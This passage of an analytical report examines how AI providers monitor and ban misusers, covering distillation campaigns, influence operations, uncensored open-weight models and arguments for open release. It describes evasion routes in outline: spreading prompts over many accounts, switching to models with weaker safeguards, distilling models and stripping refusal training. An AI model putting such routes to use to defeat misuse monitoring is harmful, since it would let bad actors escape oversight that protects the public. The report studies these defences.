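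Monitoring users instead of single prompts raised AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 with the larger of the two models the researchers tried. AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. But when the researchers set the monitor to catch 90% of harmful users, more than four in five flags were wrong. That proportion would be higher on a service where harmful users are rarer than in the test. A provider could use such a monitor to choose cases for human review, but if it banned every flagged user automatically, most of the people banned would be innocent.

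Brown and colleagues assume that the provider can trace a user's prompts to one stable identity, such as an account. An attacker who spreads 30 suspicious prompts over 30 accounts leaves only one in each history, so the monitor must again judge each prompt on its own. The researchers acknowledge this problem but reply that changing accounts takes money and effort and may create patterns that a provider can detect. They also suggest stronger identity or payment checks. Alibaba's campaign shows that a large organisation can bear the expense and effort, though they may well deter an individual.

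Resellers cause the opposite error by mixing many people's prompts in one history, so one customer's questions can get the others banned. Cross-session monitoring also requires the provider to keep prompts, which conflicts with zero data retention. Anthropic argues that safe access to advanced biology capabilities will require enough stored data to identify misuse. This is reasonable after the research-platform case, but a hospital or law firm may have chosen zero data retention to protect its patients or clients.

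### Working with other companies

A single provider may see only part of a campaign, because operators deliberately divide their work among several services. NSA, CISA and FBI therefore recommend that model providers, cloud companies and services that offer access to many models compare their observations. After the summer campaign, OpenAI shared information with the Frontier Model Forum, partly because it believed other companies' models had the same weakness. Sharing matters more when evaders can change providers, as the Chinese company Zhipu did when Anthropic's safeguards hindered it.

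Anthropic shared its findings in the research-platform case too, and the operator still returned within days. Sharing probably helps more with fixing common weaknesses and spotting networks than with keeping out a person who has a new identity. It also makes mistakes more harmful, because an innocent user could lose access to several services because of one company's suspicion.

The agencies also advise companies that suspect distillation to subtly alter their models' answers to make them less useful for training. A wrongly suspected customer would then unknowingly pay for worse answers and would have no ban to appeal.

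Investigations of these networks can also expose people who never signed up with the provider. Anthropic found that over ten days Moonshot had forwarded almost 300,000 requests from its own customers to Claude and presented Claude's answers as coming from its Kimi model. One customer, an engineer at a major Chinese state-owned company, sent internal code and working credentials with no way of knowing that Anthropic would receive them.

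## Banned users who turn to other models, including open-weight ones

Alibaba and the research platform worked hard to regain access to Claude, but a banned user can also switch to another model. Other companies offer similar models, and anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model privately. How much a ban hurts an operation depends on what the operation needed the model for and how well the alternatives do that job.

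### What a ban takes from an influence operation

AI companies use the Breakout Scale to rate how far influence operations spread, from Category One to Category Six, the highest. Anthropic gave a Category Two rating to a network run by LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency. LKM used Claude to write or rewrite articles for about 70 fake news sites, sometimes slanting the same story in opposite directions for different audiences. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and more than 300 fake accounts on X promoted them. Anthropic's ban cut off LKM's access to Claude, but Anthropic had no control over the websites or the X accounts.

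In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned a Russian operation in Latin America, the first it had disrupted to reach Category Five. The operators secretly controlled the Social Research Center, a supposed think tank, and spread false stories about Ukraine and local politics. During protests in May, they released fake audio of a water company employee claiming that Bolivia's government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government had to deny the claim, according to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (Johnson, 2026).

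ChatGPT played a fairly small part in the campaign. The operators mainly used it to write internal reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them creating campaign content with it, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The think tank's employees in Latin America, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians, wrote much of its published research themselves. The operators also used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings, as Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, so the ban removed some help with the campaign. But it left the think tank, its staff and its contacts in place.

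OpenAI's public report probably did more damage than the ban, because the center's employees could now learn who they worked for. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) reports that the operators' messages to their bosses also revealed details of campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia. If the operators now write those messages with a private model, OpenAI will no longer see them.

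An operation's small audience does not show that a ban worked. LKM's articles had drawn little engagement before Anthropic acted. Anthropic says it intervened early, but the sites were already publishing on 11 September 2025 and the company's report covers disruptions from December onwards, so the network probably had at least eleven weeks to find an audience. Most influence operations fail to find one anyway. Johnson notes that few of the campaigns OpenAI tracks rise above Category One or Two, and OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) found no meaningful breakout from a Chinese campaign against American data centres. Showing that a ban limited an operation's reach would require comparing its output and audience before and after the ban, and neither company has published that comparison for these cases.

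An operation's reach also depends heavily on who posts its content. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a user linked to the pro-Russian Rybar network who generated seven tweets with a single prompt. OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. One got over 150,000 views from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while another got 57 views from an account with 827 followers. A ChatGPT ban doesn't remove an operation's social media accounts or their followers. Part of a Chinese operation that Nimmo and colleagues exposed in 2025 kept posting on X after OpenAI had banned its ChatGPT accounts.

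### Moving to another company's model

Some operations use several companies' models at once, so a ban removes only one of their tools. Anthropic found a network of fake dating apps that used Claude for conversations, a smaller model from another developer to suggest replies, and a third model to make profile pictures. An operator like this can replace a banned model without rebuilding the whole scheme.

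"Stop News", a Russian operation that OpenAI first disrupted in 2024, returned to ChatGPT in 2025. Nimmo and colleagues found that it was now writing prompts for AI-generated videos, apparently for use with other companies' models, though they could not confirm which ones. They also lowered its rating from Category Three to Category Two because later research had shown that the partnerships with British websites that justified the original rating were probably fictional, so the lower rating is not evidence that the first ban worked.

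In two other cases, Anthropic and OpenAI found related activity on both their services. In 2025, Anthropic exposed an influence operation that OpenAI linked to an actor it had disrupted the year before. Anthropic also found an operator mass-producing political tweets in Kenya after OpenAI shared a tip about repeat offenders on its own service. These cases show that sharing information is useful, but they do not prove that a ban drove anyone to a rival, because the operators may have been using both services all along.

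The February report includes a clearer case of an operation that went ahead without ChatGPT, although it followed a refusal rather than a ban. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently started without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI eventually banned the account.

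The user also claimed that police teams in their province had experimented with the Chinese language models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, and with YOLOv8, which recognises objects in images. OpenAI says the wider effort apparently focused on open-weight models running locally, but it could not confirm the claim about these three. The report also does not establish that any of them was used in the Takaichi campaign.

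The campaign did badly, whatever it used in place of ChatGPT. The most popular meme OpenAI found on Pixiv, a Japanese art site, had 108 views, and the user reported that social media platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. Those removals probably limited the campaign more than ChatGPT's refusal did, because they took away its means of reaching people.

Users also switch models to avoid safeguards. Zhipu, the Chinese AI company, tried to copy the hacking abilities of Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, but Fable's safeguards hindered the attempt. Its employees then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. Strong safeguards on one model are much less effective if another model with similar abilities lacks them. Anthropic could have closed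 part of this gap itself, since Opus 4.6 is also its model.

### What changes with open weights

A developer cannot monitor private use of an open-weight model or recall downloaded copies. If it later discovers a dangerous weakness and releases a safer version, users can keep using the old one.

Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company because the larger models need expensive hardware. The host can keep records, run classifiers and ban customers, much as OpenAI and Anthropic do. But a customer banned by one host may find the same model at another, whereas someone banned from Claude has to find another way to access it or accept a different model.

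### The study of uncensored models

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the first systematic study of "uncensored" models, which lack proper safeguards against producing harmful content. Hugging Face, a popular website for sharing open-weight models, hosted over 700,000 language models by June 2024. Testing them all would have taken far too long, so the researchers collected 17,104 candidates from the site, mostly by searching for terms such as "uncensored".

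The researchers then mapped how these models were related. A model built from an uncensored one, or trained on data with the refusals removed, is probably uncensored too. They used the models' descriptions to label 1,218 as uncensored and 1,218 as not, then trained a classifier to judge the rest by their descriptions and related models. It identified 11,598 uncensored models.

To check the labels, the researchers sent 55 harmful prompts to each of 106 models. The table gives the percentage of prompts the models did not refuse.

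| Type of prompt | Uncensored models | Censored models |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 89% | 30% |
| Political campaigning | 81% | 22% |
| Fraud and deception | 79% | 25% |
| Adult content | 40% | 15% |
| All 11 categories | 69% | 23% |

Uncensored models were about three times as likely as the supposedly safe models to answer the prompts, and other AI models rated the uncensored models' answers as much more harmful on average. The uncensored models still refused almost a third of the prompts. The supposedly safe models answered almost a quarter, so someone who wants harmful text may not need an uncensored model.

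The download figures probably overstate interest in uncensored models. The 11,598 models had about 179 million downloads in total, an average of 15,461 each, but ten models account for nearly half of these. Several of the ten are general-purpose models, such as Mistral-7B-v0.1, which had almost 20 million downloads and counts as uncensored because it has no moderation mechanisms. Most people who downloaded it were probably ordinary developers.

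Lin and colleagues found much less direct evidence of criminal use. Through seven directories of AI tools, they identified 52 web applications that ran on uncensored models and offered services such as erotic role-play, unrestricted chat and help with hacking. Some of the role-play involved child sexual abuse. On three underground forums, they found 32 listings related to uncensored models, including guidance on building cheap alternatives to commercial criminal chatbots. These counts are a minimum because they miss anyone who downloads a model and uses it privately.

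Evidence from 2026 is also hard to interpret. The security company CrowdStrike found that one hacker had used open-source AI tools to breach three organisations in five days, according to CyberScoop's *Apereo hacks show how hard an experienced hacker can go* (2026). But an open-source tool does not necessarily use an open-weight model. For example, several of the hacking operations that Anthropic disrupted combined Claude with publicly available attack software or variants of it.

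### Who can still intervene

The developer of an open-weight model can train it to refuse harmful requests before release, but others can undo this training. Once one person does this and shares the result, anyone can download it. Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model may be a more lasting safeguard, since removing refusals does not teach a model anything new. A skilled user could still train the model on the missing knowledge.

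Illicit distillation can get around both measures. Anthropic found that a model trained on a stronger model's answers can help someone gain dangerous biological or hacking capabilities, even when those answers contain little about either subject. The stronger model's safeguards do not carry over to the new model. Alibaba used Claude's answers to train its Qwen models, some of which it has released with open weights. If Alibaba releases the weights of the models trained on Claude's answers, people banned from Claude could run a model with some of Claude's abilities on their own computers.

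Once a model is public, the websites that share it can label or remove it. Hugging Face had flagged only 1,916 of the 11,598 uncensored models (16.5%) as not suitable for all audiences, and Lin and colleagues say it intervenes only when users complain. A third of the models had spread to five other platforms. Removing a model makes it harder for new users to find, but people who have already downloaded it keep their copies.

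Web applications are easier to stop, because they need hosting and usually a way to collect payments. One of them, Muah.AI, reportedly had over 14,000 active users, many paying $19.99 a month. A host that shut down an abusive service of that size would affect thousands of users at once, without having to identify any of them.

Developers can also use their licences to challenge misuse. Lin and colleagues found that application operators were breaching the terms of at least 25.5% of the uncensored models they used. A developer could sue such an operator or complain to its host, but a software licence is unlikely to deter someone planning fraud.

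Criminal law applies to private use too. Hacking and fraud are crimes whichever model the offender uses, and they leave victims, payments and malware that police can investigate. An offender's own computer may also contain evidence. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) describes prompt logs that the security group Cisco Talos collected from attackers' machines running AI tools. But prosecution usually comes after the harm, and many offenders live where the victim's police cannot reach them.

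### Why banned users still want closed models

A ban can keep misusers from a dangerous ability only until an open-weight model matches it. Suppose a closed model gains such an ability in January and an open-weight model matches it in September. Bans can then keep misusers from that ability for eight months at most. That period is shorter if misusers cannot access the best closed model. Apart from Zhipu's attempt, none of the misuse in Anthropic's September 2026 report involved its most capable models. With the same eight-month gap, misusers banned from a closed model whose abilities are already six months old would have an open-weight replacement in two months.

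Yet many banned users try hard to get back into closed models, which suggests that those models offer them more than the alternatives do. The research platform returned to Claude within days, and Talos's logs came from attackers using Claude Code, Codex, Cursor or Gemini, all of which rely on cloud-based AI. The logs are useful because they don't come from the companies that sell the models. But Talos was studying how criminals use cloud-based AI, so we can't tell from its findings how many others prefer to run a model privately. The rest of the evidence has a similar bias, because OpenAI and Anthropic report on their own users and nobody can observe private users in a comparable way.

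A banned user who returns to a closed model may not need one more capable than the open-weight alternatives. Closed models work immediately, without special hardware or much technical skill, and they can be very cheap for someone using a free account, a discount reseller or a stolen key. The Chinese law-enforcement user continued to polish reports with ChatGPT while claiming that colleagues had local models, and the Russians behind the Latin American operation used VPNs to reach ChatGPT for their own paperwork. Many open-weight models can edit a report, so these users probably chose ChatGPT more out of convenience or habit than for its capability.

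Price and convenience explain much less about the Chinese AI companies' choices. Alibaba and Zhipu can run their own models, yet together they used thousands of fake accounts to collect Claude's answers. When Fable's safeguards hindered Zhipu, it turned to other closed American models rather than its own. The closed models evidently had abilities that these companies considered worth the trouble.

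Hackers probably fall in between. Breaking into a network can take many steps, and a model that makes fewer mistakes may save an attacker a lot of work. A ban is therefore likely to hinder a hacker more than it hinders a propagandist who wants batches of short posts. Some users may prefer a weaker model that refuses less, as Muah.AI's paying customers presumably do, and a ban from ChatGPT would hardly affect them.

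### The case for open release

Developers release open weights partly to speed up progress, because others can study, adapt and distribute a model without depending on its maker. A hospital can run such a model without sending patients' records to another company. Moonshot forwarded an engineer's code and credentials to Anthropic. The engineer would not have exposed them by using a model that ran on the employer's own computers.

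Open weights also protect people from providers' mistakes. Someone who depends on AI for work and is wrongly banned has an alternative if they can run a model themselves. The same is true of people in countries where a provider doesn't offer its service, including dissidents who would be unwise to show identity documents.

The strongest reply is that a developer cannot take back open weights after releasing them, whereas a provider that releases a closed model too early can add safeguards or withdraw it. This matters a great deal if the model could help someone make a biological weapon, but little if it adds nothing to what people can already download. A developer can reduce the risk by first offering a new model only through its own service, seeing how people try to misuse it, and then deciding whether to publish the weights.
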